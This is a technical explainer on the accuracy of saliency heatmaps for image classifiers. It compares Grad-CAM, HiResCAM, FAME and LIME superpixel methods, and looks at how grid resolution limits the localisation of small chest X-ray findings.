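A person looking at a heatmap wants to know about a specific cell in one image, and a gradient averaged over thousands of images only describes a typical cell. In *FAME* (Feature Activation Map Explanation), Zhang and Günther (2026) traced individual cells by changing the image to suppress each cell's activation. They added up the absolute values of all channels at one position in the 7×7 grid and computed the gradient of that sum with respect to the pixels. Then they changed the pixel values by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that reduced the sum, and repeated this 500 times. The pixels that had changed most formed the map for that cell. They blurred the map slightly and scaled it to its own maximum.

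When ResNet-101 was given a photograph of a bear, some cells traced back to a small area such as the head or an ear, and others to much of the body and the surrounding background. Zhang and Günther also applied the method to three face-recognition networks of increasing depth. In the shallowest, IResNet34, each cell drew on a fairly fixed area near its own position. In IResNet50 and IResNet101, the areas were larger and had shifted, so cells in the top row responded mainly to the middle of the face. Zhang and Günther conclude that enlarging the grid and laying it over the image is unreliable for deep networks.

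This evidence includes only pictures of a few examples and doesn't measure how far or how often the areas had moved. The method also finds the pixels that most easily turn a cell off, which may not be the ones that activated it. Scaling each map to its own maximum hides how strongly the cell depended on any of those pixels.

Luo and colleagues showed that influence is usually strongest near the centre of the receptive field, so the peak of a heatmap should still be roughly in the right place. Kim and colleagues found that the spread of influence in ResNets stopped growing with depth, which counts against a general rule that deeper networks have less local cells. But both groups measured cells in the middle of the grid, where this reasoning works best. A cell at the top edge has only padding above it, so its influence has to come from below. If it has the same 60-pixel spread as a central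 cell, the average position of that influence is about 50 pixels from the edge, beyond the cell's own 32-pixel square. This would explain part of the shift that Zhang and Günther saw in the top row, even without anything unusual in the trained network.

A bright cell near the middle of a ResNet heatmap is decent evidence about the general area but poor evidence about its borders. If the cell is near the edge of the image, its true source probably lies further in. To check a particular cell, Luo and colleagues' method sets the gradient to 1 at that cell and 0 at all others, then propagates it back to the pixels. This takes one backward pass per image. The result for a single image is patchy, but averaging over many images makes it clearer.

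### How FAME compares with Grad-CAM

FAME can also explain a class score by lowering the raw score of the class instead of the activity of a cell. The changed pixels then form the map directly, with no grid to enlarge. Zhang and Günther tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, five from each class, all of which their networks classified correctly. They measured IoU with boxes around the objects at three thresholds. They also used ROAD, a test that removes the highest-ranked 10%, 30% or 50% of pixels and records how much the network's performance falls. Higher values are better in every column.

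| Map | IoU at 0.3 (%) | IoU at 0.5 (%) | IoU at 0.7 (%) | ROAD, 10% removed | ROAD, 30% removed | ROAD, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.76 | 23.38 | 10.24 | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| FAME | 46.09 | 29.09 | 10.79 | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 |
| FullGrad-CAM | 48.81 | 33.05 | 13.14 | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 |

FAME outperforms Grad-CAM most clearly in the first 10% of pixels, where it scores 60% higher. By 50%, Grad-CAM is slightly ahead. FullGrad-CAM, which combines gradients from the input and all the layers, has the best IoU at every threshold but does worse than Grad-CAM when 10% or 30% of the pixels are removed.

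The result at 10% is less surprising than it looks, because FAME selects the pixels whose alteration lowers the class score fastest, and ROAD then alters those pixels and checks whether the network does worse. The test is close to what FAME optimises, so it can't show which map better describes how the network used the original image. FAME also can't resolve single pixels, because its blur has a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels. For 700 pairs of faces, Zhang and Günther's implementation of FAME took 2,116 seconds, while Grad-CAM took 366.

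### One weight for every place

Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with the value 4. The later layers use the left cell, where the gradient of the raw class score is 2, and ignore the right cell, where it is 0. Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to get a weight of 1, which gives both cells a value of 4. The heatmap colours them equally, although the left cell contributed 2 × 4 = 8 to the score and the right cell contributed nothing.

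With other values, the map can be brightest at a cell that the network did not use. If the left cell has the value 1 instead, Grad-CAM assigns 1 to it and 4 to the unused right cell.

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell's value by that cell's own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

This gives 8 and 0 in the first example, and 2 and 0 in the second. The method uses the same forward and backward pass as Grad-CAM, so it adds almost no computation.

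Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network that ends in one fully connected layer, meaning one that multiplies every value in its input by a weight and adds up the results. Let wₖ(i, j) be the weight which that layer gives to feature map k at position (i, j) for the class in question. The raw class score is then

y = Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) Aₖ(i, j) + b

where b is a constant. The gradient at each position is simply wₖ(i, j), so H(i, j) is the exact amount that the cell added to the score. All the cells together add up to y − b. A positive cell raised the score, a negative cell lowered it, and a cell at zero made no net difference.

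The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only if a single fully connected layer follows it. VGG has three fully connected layers with nonlinear steps between them. A cell's gradient then describes the effect of a very small change in the cell's value, so multiplying the gradient by the full value may not give the cell's actual contribution. The same is true of maps from earlier layers in any network. Draelos and Carin say they know of no gradient-based method that has such a guarantee for every architecture and also distinguishes reliably between classes.

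HiResCAM's guarantee also does not extend to pixels. HiResCAM computes what each cell added to the score, and the software then enlarges the grid as it would for Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin call this enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships. Because receptive fields are so wide, this reasoning holds for the rough position of the evidence but not for its outline.

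### How averaging changes real maps

Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. They removed the averaging over the grid before the single fully connected layer, because the original networks produce identical maps for the two methods.

The first test measured the distance between each map and the true contributions of the cells. For HiResCAM it was always 0, as the proof implied. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet-34 variant it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. These distances have no natural scale, but they show that averaging changes the maps for all 20 classes, and for some much more than others.

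Grad-CAM localised objects slightly better than HiResCAM. With the best threshold for each class, its IoU with the outlined objects was 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% on the ResNet-34 variant, and 29.4% against 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin reject IoU as a test of whether an explanation is correct, but they suggest that if a map is known to be exact, low IoU is evidence about the classifier. By that standard, both of their networks seem to have used the objects' surroundings to some extent.

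They suspected that Grad-CAM scored higher because it tends to spread beyond the areas the network used. To see how people perceived the maps, they showed crowd workers the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side for 250 combinations of image and class, without saying which was which. Five workers answered each of three questions about every pair, giving 3,750 answers from 42 people. Workers more often called the Grad-CAM highlight smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, bigger in 16, and more focused on the object in 18. For dogs, 71% of answers called the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 14% the HiResCAM one. Potted plants were the main exception, with 22% calling the Grad-CAM highlight bigger and 68% the HiResCAM one.

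Someone who picks an explanation method by eye would therefore tend to pick Grad-CAM, even for networks where it is provably less accurate. In an example the researchers worked through, averaging gave more weight to feature maps that happened to cover much of the object, although the network had used them in only some places. This made the highlighted patch fuller and more plausible.

Grad-CAM's averaging can also highlight the wrong organ on medical scans. Draelos and Carin applied Grad-CAM and HiResCAM to a network trained to detect 83 kinds of abnormality in chest CT scans. In their examples of two lung findings, HiResCAM highlights the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlights the heart and body wall for the same network and scan. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM picture might reject the classifier for relying on irrelevant anatomy.

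Their companion paper, *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021), suggests a possible cause. These lung abnormalities appear light grey on a scan, so the network probably has filters that respond to light grey. The heart is a lighter grey than the surrounding lung tissue and activates the same filters more strongly. If the later layers use those filters only over the lungs, the gradients over the heart are near zero, but Grad-CAM still highlights the heart because it applies a single weight to each filter across the whole image, as in the two-cell example with the values 1 and 4. The paper also reports that Grad-CAM's maps overlapped less with the relevant organ than HiResCAM's for five different networks, so the problem was not confined to a few selected scans.

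### A network that cannot use the bottom of the image

In most networks, nobody knows for certain which parts of an image had no effect. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) modified VGG-16 so that this was known. They removed the last pooling layer, so that the 14×14 grid of the last convolutional layer feeds directly into the first fully connected layer. They then set all of that layer's weights from the bottom nine rows of the grid to zero and kept them at zero throughout training on ImageNet, so only the top five rows could affect the class scores.

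The masked network's top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of the validation images, against 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0%, against 90.4%. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the loss is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the centre.

Disconnecting nine of 14 rows removes 64% of the grid but hides only 24% of the image from the network, the bottom 54 pixel rows. The percentages differ because a cell's receptive field is larger than the area the cell covers on the grid. The lowest connected row of cells covers pixel rows 64 to 79, counting from zero, but its receptive field is 196 pixels high and extends 90 pixels further down, to row 169. The network could therefore use the top 170 rows of pixels, rather than only the 80 that the connected cells cover.

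The researchers then made two sets of 100 test images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the blind strip. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the results so the lower animal was mostly in the strip.

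A correct map would leave the strip blank. To measure how far each method departed from this, Taimeskhanov and colleagues calculated the square root of the sum of the squared values in the strip, then expressed it as a percentage of the same quantity for the whole map. Their 2025 extended abstract, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, adds one more method, Opti-CAM. All the methods in the table are relatives of Grad-CAM, and the row for a uniform map is a calculated reference value.

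| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Each score is 100 times the square root of the strip's share of the map's total squared values, so it is not the percentage of the map's colour that falls in the strip. The strip makes up 24.1% of the image, so a map with the same value everywhere, which contains no information about position, would score 49.1. Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 is a little under half of that. A map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its total squared value in the strip, compared with 24% for the uniform map. The scores varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 for Grad-CAM on STACK-MIX.

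Grad-CAM highlighted the part of the image that the network could use more strongly, but it also highlighted an animal that could not have affected the prediction. The mask blocks only the connection to the fully connected layer, so the convolutional filters still respond to the lower animal as they do to the upper one. The gradients are positive in some of the top rows and exactly zero in the bottom nine, but Grad-CAM averages them into one weight that it applies to the whole feature map. HiResCAM leaves the lower cells blank because it multiplies each cell by its own gradient. It does so even though VGG falls outside the guarantee, because a disconnected cell always has a gradient of zero.

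The test images make the problem as visible as possible. An ordinary photograph with grass at the bottom would activate fewer of the filters that matter for the animal, so its strip would probably be fainter. However, the score counts only colour within the 54 pixel rows and ignores colour over the disconnected cells higher up, which also added nothing to the class score.

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM can miss areas that affected the prediction. Only the top five rows of its grid can have nonzero values, so its enlarged map is blank from pixel row 88 down, yet the network could respond to pixels as far down as row 169. If an animal's paws in that band of 82 rows, more than a third of the image, had affected the prediction, HiResCAM would show nothing there. The colour would appear further up, in the cells whose receptive fields include the paws. Using each cell's own gradient solves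 the problem of averaging but doesn't correct this shift in location.

### The theorem behind the experiment

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that Grad-CAM colours unused areas in a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a step that sets negative values to zero, a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in each block, and a single linear layer. The weights from the lower half of the pooled grid are zero. All other weights are random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, as they would be before training. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any position satisfies

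E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/16π) × (τ²/hw) × ‖m‖

Here h×w is the size of the grid before pooling, and h′×w′ is its size afterwards. ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values in the image patch that the filter covers at that position. The right-hand side is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it does not depend on whether the position lies in the used or the unused half. Grad-CAM is therefore expected to colour every part of the image that is not completely black.

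The theorem is weaker than it may seem. Before training, a feature map's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the weighted sum at each position. Grad-CAM then replaces negative sums with zero, which makes the average positive. The theorem shows that Grad-CAM has no mechanism for leaving an unused area blank, but in an untrained network the used half contains no evidence to highlight either. Taimeskhanov and colleagues defend studying untrained networks by citing work in which networks often stay close to their starting weights during training. The trained VGG result is a stronger reason for concern, because that network's weights reflect real features and Grad-CAM still highlighted the strip.

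### When averaging does no harm

In a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, because the network averages each final feature map over the grid, which gives every cell in that map the same gradient. Draelos and Carin list GoogLeNet and DenseNet as further examples. In the FAME comparison on ImageNet, HiResCAM's IoU and removal scores were practically identical to Grad-CAM's, as expected for the ResNets.

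Averaging over the grid makes the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps identical, even when people replace the final linear layer with several layers, as they often do to adapt a network to a new task. But the cell values then no longer add up to the class score, because that guarantee depends on the single linear layer. At earlier layers of a ResNet, gradients vary from place to place, so the two maps can disagree, and neither has a guarantee.

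Averaging can matter a lot when this condition fails, as it does in the face-recognition networks that Zhang and Günther used. These networks flatten the last feature maps into a single list, so the next layer can treat every position differently. Zhang and Günther removed or restored pixels in the order given by each map, and tracked how often the network could still tell whether two photographs showed the same person. For frontal and profile views with IResNet101, the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, was 74.91 for Grad-CAM, 55.82 for FAME and 59.26 for a version of Grad-CAM that keeps a separate gradient for each position. On insertion, where higher is better, Grad-CAM scored 85.21, FAME 96.24 and the modified Grad-CAM 94.36.

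Using separate gradients therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between Grad-CAM and FAME on both tests, even though the map was still enlarged from a coarse grid in the usual way. For these networks, at least, most of Grad-CAM's poor result came from averaging the gradients, and relatively little came from the distance between a cell and the pixels that influence it.

Before relying on a heatmap, one can compute Grad-CAM and HiResCAM from the same backward pass and subtract them before any scaling. At the last layer of an unmodified ResNet, the difference should be zero apart from rounding, and a larger one points to a coding mistake or the wrong layer. In VGG or another network that flattens its feature grid, a large difference marks areas where Grad-CAM's single weight per channel doesn't match the local gradients. If a conclusion rests on one of those areas, HiResCAM is the safer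 map, but it is exact only if a single fully connected layer follows.

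## Reading a heatmap over a small target: findings in chest X-rays

Findings on chest X-rays vary widely in size. According to *High resolution weakly supervised localization architectures for medical images* (2020), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) takes up more than 17% of the image on average, while a nodule, a small round spot in the lung, takes up much less than 1%. The average nodule is therefore smaller than one cell in ResNet-50's last grid. A Grad-CAM map can still highlight roughly the right part of the lung, but most of the highlighted area will lie outside the nodule.

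### A 15 mm nodule on the grid

If a chest X-ray 400 mm wide is shrunk to 224 pixels across for ResNet-50, a nodule 15 mm across becomes 8.4 pixels wide. A tight box around it covers 71 pixels, about 7% of a 32 × 32-pixel Grad-CAM cell, and the round nodule itself covers about 5%. *NoduLoCC2026* (2026), a nodule-detection contest, defines nodules as 3 to 30 mm across. At this scale, even a 30 mm nodule would be only about 17 pixels wide.

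*Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) gives the median size of boxes that radiologists drew on images 1,024 pixels wide: 28×28 pixels for calcifications, 45×45 for nodules and 147×147 for masses. If the images were scaled to 224 pixels wide, these boxes would be about 6, 10 and 32 pixels wide, so only the typical mass would be as large as a heatmap cell.

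If a map highlights exactly the cell that contains the 15 mm nodule, its IoU with the box is 0.07. The smoothly enlarged version has 628 pixels above half the maximum, so its IoU is at most 0.11. A map can therefore score this low even when it is as accurate as the grid allows.

Many researchers also report a hit rate, the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the radiologist's outline. Barring ties, the highest point of a bilinearly enlarged map lies at the centre of a cell. A nodule in a random position covers such a centre only 7% of the time, so Grad-CAM could pick the right cell for every patient and still miss 93% of these nodules.

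The table repeats the calculation for other input sizes, assuming a network with 32-pixel cells.

| Input width, pixels | Grid | Cell width on the film | Nodule width, pixels | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 7×7 | 57 mm | 8.4 | 7% |
| 320 | 10×10 | 40 mm | 12.0 | 14% |
| 512 | 16×16 | 25 mm | 19.2 | 36% |
| 1,024 | 32×32 | 12.5 mm | 38.4 | 100% |

### The CheXlocalize benchmark

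CheXlocalize, from 2022, is the usual reference for how well heatmaps locate findings on chest X-rays. Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (AIMI) distributes the data, which includes 234 X-rays for validation and 668 for testing. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on these X-rays. Three other radiologists also outlined the findings in the test set and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the first two serves as a human benchmark.

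The benchmark compared seven explanation methods on three types of network, using images 320 pixels wide. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM work from a coarse grid. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation assign a value to each pixel, and occlusion covers one square of the image at a time. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally did best, but its average IoU was 24.0% below the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% below theirs.

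The gap was widest for lung lesions, a category that includes nodules and masses. Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 76.2% below the radiologists', and its hit rate was 65.9% below. Grad-CAM also located support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, poorly. Its IoU for them was 0.163 and its hit rate 0.355, even though the network detected them with an AUC of 0.969. That AUC means the network would score a random image with a device above a random image without one 96.9% of the time.

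Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two findings. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, it was 128.1% higher. Radiologists often disagree about where such hazy areas end, and their highest IoU on any finding, for cardiomegaly, was only 0.720. A low IoU therefore needs to be compared with a human score. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' on any finding.

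The researchers then tested how Grad-CAM's IoU depended on the size and shape of the finding. They scaled each property from 0, the lowest value for that type of finding, to 1, the highest. On average, IoU rose by 0.566 from the smallest to the largest example. It fell by 0.425 from the least to the most elongated, and by 0.256 from the least to the most irregular in outline. These effects come from separate regressions, so they can't be added together, and small findings may also tend to be elongated.

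The number of separate areas had no significant effect on Grad-CAM's own scores, but it helped predict the gap between Grad-CAM's hit rate and the radiologists'. When the researchers inspected the maps with a radiologist, they saw that Grad-CAM often joined several areas into one large patch. They suspected the small grid caused this, since the software stretches it over X-rays that are usually about 2,000 pixels wide.

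*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested newly trained networks on 520 of the benchmark's findings. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists' points. ViT-B/16 reached only 38.1%, although its 20×20 grid had four times as many cells as DenseNet-121's. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, DenseNet-121's hit rate for cardiomegaly was 96.4%. At two hospitals in Vietnam, its hit rate for pleural thickening, which is usually a thin band along the edge of the lung, was 5.3%.

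### Larger models

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether larger networks locate small findings better. They compared 11 models, ranging from a DenseNet with 6.9 million parameters to ViT-L/16 with 302.8 million, on three sets of 224-pixel images: the cats and dogs described earlier, X-rays of COVID-19 infections and X-rays of pneumothorax.

The five explanation methods had very different resolutions. Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP give each pixel its own value. Feature permutation, which swaps blocks between images and measures the loss in performance, uses a 14×14 grid of 16-pixel blocks. Grad-CAM uses the network's last grid, which is 7×7 for the convolutional models. The table shows the lowest and highest average scores among the 11 models. The score is again the share of the map's highest-valued pixels that lie inside the outline.

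| Images | Random map (approximate) | Grad-CAM | Feature permutation | Pixel-level methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.297 | 0.313–0.458 | 0.293–0.372 | 0.320–0.367 |
| COVID-19 | 0.181 | 0.195–0.349 | 0.258–0.377 | 0.198–0.296 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.014 | 0.009–0.024 | 0.009–0.022 | 0.014–0.033 |

For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM was close to chance, even though the models detected the condition with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.87. It did no better on larger models, scoring 0.014 on ResNet-18 and 0.013 on ResNet-101, and 0.024 on DenseNet-121 and 0.017 on DenseNet-201. In terms of resolution, this is unsurprising, because the deeper versions of these networks end in the same 7×7 grid as the shallower ones.

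Cedro and Chlebus offer two explanations for the pneumothorax results. The outline is small, so a slight error in position can miss it completely, and the models may have relied on something outside it. The pixel-level methods have no coarse grid, yet they placed at most 3.3% of their highest-valued pixels inside the outline, so a finer grid alone probably would not have fixed Grad-CAM's scores. But pixel-level maps are often noisy, so their failure is weak evidence that the models ignored the pneumothorax.

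### Larger images

In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) trained a separate DenseNet-121 for each image size, from 64 to 1,024 pixels wide. They kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map above half its maximum, drew boxes around them, and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1. The table gives the mean precision, which also penalises extra boxes in the wrong place.

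| Finding | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.326 |
| Mass | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.330 | 0.417 | 0.508 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.114 | 0.804 | 0.946 | 0.792 | 0.242 |

If extra boxes are ignored, the map located none of the 18 nodules at 256 pixels, five at 512 and 11 at 1,024. Wollek and colleagues conclude that low resolution forces a network to learn spurious features.

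The grid accounts for part of this. The average nodule box in their test set would cover about 86 pixels in a 128-pixel image. If one 32-pixel cell is hot, the box around it covers 1,024 pixels, so the IoU is 0.08 and the map fails even if that cell is in the right place. At 256 pixels, the same calculation gives 0.34, which would pass easily. But neighbouring cells often respond together, and a two-by-two patch of cells would lower the IoU to 0.08 again. The zero at 256 pixels could therefore come from patches that were in the right place but too large, as well as from a network that used the wrong evidence. Some of the maps shown in the paper do highlight the wrong place.

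The maps improved partly because the networks recognised nodules better at higher resolution, with AUC rising from 0.761 at 256 pixels to 0.803 at 1,024. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) also found that small, well-defined findings and those that depend on a clear boundary gained most when images grew from 224 to 512 pixels. *Impact of Input Resolution in Mammographic Mass Detection* (2026) tested networks that draw boxes directly, without a heatmap. On one mammogram with two small masses side by side, one of nine models found both at 512×416 pixels, and seven did at 1,600×1,280. Small masses remained the hardest to detect at every resolution.

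For cardiomegaly, by contrast, precision fell from 0.946 to 0.242 between 256 and 1,024 pixels, while AUC barely changed (0.906 and 0.908). Wollek and colleagues saw that the high-resolution maps still highlighted the heart, but only parts of it. A network can probably recognise an enlarged heart from part of its outline, and a fine grid may highlight only that part where a coarse one would colour the whole heart. If so, the drop in precision is weak evidence of a fault in the map or the network.

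### Finding the cause of a poor overlap

A map may overlap poorly with a finding because the grid is too coarse, because the network relied on another part of the image, or because someone chose a bad threshold. The CheXlocalize paper points out that localisation scores can't show whether the model or the map is at fault.

The threshold is the easiest to check, by recalculating the IoU at several values. The CheXlocalize researchers searched for the best threshold for each finding on the validation images, and the comparison with the radiologists didn't change significantly, so the threshold was not the main cause of the gap there. The rule for turning a map into boxes can matter more. With *CLARiTy* (2025), a vision transformer for locating findings on chest X-rays, the localisation score at an IoU of 0.5 was 0.144 under one rule and 0.261 under another. The hit rate needs no threshold,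 so a map with a good hit rate but a poor IoU may have the wrong threshold or cells that are too large.

To find the best score the grid permits, one can average the radiologist's outline over each cell, enlarge the result exactly as for Grad-CAM, and score it against the original outline. For the 15 mm nodule in the middle of a cell, this gives an IoU of 0.11 at a threshold of half the maximum. If the actual Grad-CAM map scores 0.10, the grid explains nearly all of the shortfall. If it scores 0, the highlighted patch is in the wrong place, and the grid is at most a small part of the explanation.

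A misplaced patch still doesn't prove that the network used the wrong evidence. The receptive field may have shifted the patch, or Grad-CAM's averaging may have highlighted the wrong organ, as in the CT scans described earlier, though averaging isn't a concern for the last layer of a standard DenseNet-121 or ResNet. Changing the image provides the most direct evidence. If hiding the nodule barely changes the class score, but hiding a marker in the corner lowers it sharply, the network probably relied on the marker.

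Another option is to build a network whose evidence is easier to trace. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cuts 512-pixel X-rays into 64 squares, scores each square separately, and averages the raw scores, so a map of the scores shows exactly how much each square contributed to the decision. On CheXlocalize, these maps had a mean hit rate of 0.485, against 0.376 for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network of the same type, and the two networks classified about equally well (AUC 0.907 and 0.908). The squares are 64 pixels wide, twice the width of a cell in the ordinary network's last grid, although averaging maps from shifted copies of the image can smooth out the blocks. Large cells therefore don't fully explain Grad-CAM's poor hit rate. But the two networks may rely on different evidence, so it isn't clear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to Grad-CAM itself.

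### Two errors a clinician can make

When a large patch happens to cover a lesion, a clinician may conclude that the network used the lesion and so trust its decision. Suppose the lungs fill a third of a 224-pixel image, and a patch from four hot cells lands on them at random. The patch has 3,700 pixels above half the maximum, so it would cover the centre of a given nodule about one time in five. Wienholt and colleagues mention an earlier network that sometimes detected pneumonia from the small "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side. If such a marker lies next to the finding, one patch can cover both.

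Chapagai and colleagues tested a broader version of this reasoning, that a map concentrated on the chest indicates a correct decision. Between 47% and 66% of the findings their networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and hospital, so there were many errors to catch. They measured how well this concentration separated correct flags from false ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Vietnam. LIME scored 0.496, 0.411 and 0.600 on smaller samples. The maps for false alarms usually looked just as plausible as those for correct flags. The study tested only concentration on the chest as a whole. A patch centred on a specific lesion could be more informative, but the study gives no reason to assume so.

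The opposite error is to reject a sound decision because the patch extends beyond the finding. For the 15 mm nodule, the area above half the maximum covers about 20 cm² of film, 11 times the nodule's area. If the nodule lies near the heart or the chest wall, the patch will almost inevitably overlap them. The clinician may then dismiss a correct warning, believing that the model responded to the heart. The CheXlocalize researchers describe rejecting a working model because of a poor map as their "nightmare scenario".

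At this scale, the patch is useful mainly as a prompt to look again at an area roughly 6 cm across. The network's confidence is a better guide to whether the finding is real, though a modest one. In Vietnam, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half whose Grad-CAM maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it only to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing flags by their maps raised the error rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

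## Dividing an image into superpixels for LIME

The network determines Grad-CAM's grid, but LIME's regions come from a separate segmentation algorithm, which the user can change. LIME needs to group pixels because a 224×224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers, and hiding a single pixel rarely changes a classifier's answer. Four common algorithms differ in how they weigh colour against distance and in how much control the user has over the number and shape of the regions.

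### Quickshift

Quickshift, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. The colour coordinates usually come from the Lab colour space, in which lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The algorithm first multiplies the colour coordinates by a setting called ratio, then works in three steps:

1. It calculates a density for each pixel, which is high if many nearby pixels have a similar colour. Every pixel in a surrounding window adds exp(−d²/2s²) to the density, where d is its distance in all five coordinates and s is the setting kernel_size.
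2. It links each pixel to the closest pixel that has a higher density. Following these links from any pixel leads to a local peak.
3. It cuts all links longer than the setting max_dist. Pixels whose links still lead to the same peak form one superpixel.

In the copy of LIME's source code on uithub, the quickshift algorithm has a kernel_size of 4, a max_dist of 200 and a ratio of 0.2. The algorithm comes from scikit-image, an image-processing library whose defaults are 5, 10 and 1.0, according to pydocs' *quickshift*.

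With a ratio of 0.2, the difference between black and white counts as much as 20 pixels of distance. If a faint spot is 5 units lighter than its surroundings, that difference adds only one pixel of distance, so quickshift can easily merge the two.

LIME's max_dist of 200 has no effect. scikit-image looks for a denser pixel only within three times kernel_size in each direction, which is 12 pixels here. Two pixels in that window can be at most about 55 units apart, even with the most different colours possible. LIME therefore produces one superpixel for every pixel that is denser than all others in its window. Lowering max_dist from 200 to 100 won't make the superpixels smaller, but lowering kernel_size usually will.

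In a uniform area, such as the black border of an X-ray, all pixels away from the edges have the same density. scikit-image breaks these ties by adding tiny random numbers, so the superpixel boundaries there are arbitrary. LIME also picks a new random seed for each run unless the user fixes one, so these boundaries can move between runs on the same image.

### SLIC, Felzenszwalb's method and compact watershed

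SLIC lets the user request a number of regions, k. It places k centres on a regular grid, S pixels apart, and moves each one slightly so that it doesn't start on an edge. It then assigns every pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels, and repeats. At the end, it joins stray fragments to a neighbouring region. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, give the distance between a pixel and a centre as

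D = √(d_c² + (d_s/S)² m²)

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance in pixels and m is a setting called compactness. High compactness produces nearly square regions, and low compactness lets the borders follow colour. Tessl lists scikit-image's defaults as 100 regions and a compactness of 10. For a 224×224-pixel image, the centres then start 22.4 pixels apart, and a lightness difference of 10 counts as much as that whole spacing. Under LIME's quickshift settings, the same difference counts as only 2 pixels, so SLIC's borders follow faint colour changes much more closely.

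Felzenszwalb's method starts with every pixel as its own region and considers pairs of neighbouring pixels in order, from the most similar to the least. It merges the two regions a pair belongs to if the difference between the pixels is small compared with the variation already inside each region. The limit for each region is the largest pixel difference accepted in the merges that formed it, plus the scale setting divided by its number of pixels. With a scale of 100, the added amount is 2 on the usual 0–255 brightness range for a region of 50 pixels, but only 0.1 for a region of 1,000. Two other settings are sigma, which blurs the image beforehand, and min_size, which removes very small regions. The user can't set the number of regions, and a clear sky may become one huge region while a patterned shirt breaks into dozens.

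Compact watershed treats a greyscale picture of edge strength as a landscape with the edges as ridges. It floods the landscape from starting points, called markers, until the pools meet, and each pool becomes a region. Plain watershed can produce very uneven fragments, according to Debian's *plot_compact_watershed.py*, so the compact version has a setting that makes it harder for a pool to reach distant pixels. If the software computes edge strength from a greyscale copy of the image, as scikit-image's example does, a border between two equally bright colours disappears.

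scikit-image's *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms* runs all four on one 256×256-pixel portrait. SLIC produced 196 regions although the code requested 250, compact watershed produced 256 from a request for 250, Felzenszwalb's method 194 and quickshift 695. That quickshift run used a smaller kernel than LIME's and a max_dist of 6, and its regions averaged 94 pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs, which they segmented with LIME's defaults, had regions of about 1,490 pixels. The name of the algorithm therefore says little about the size of the regions.

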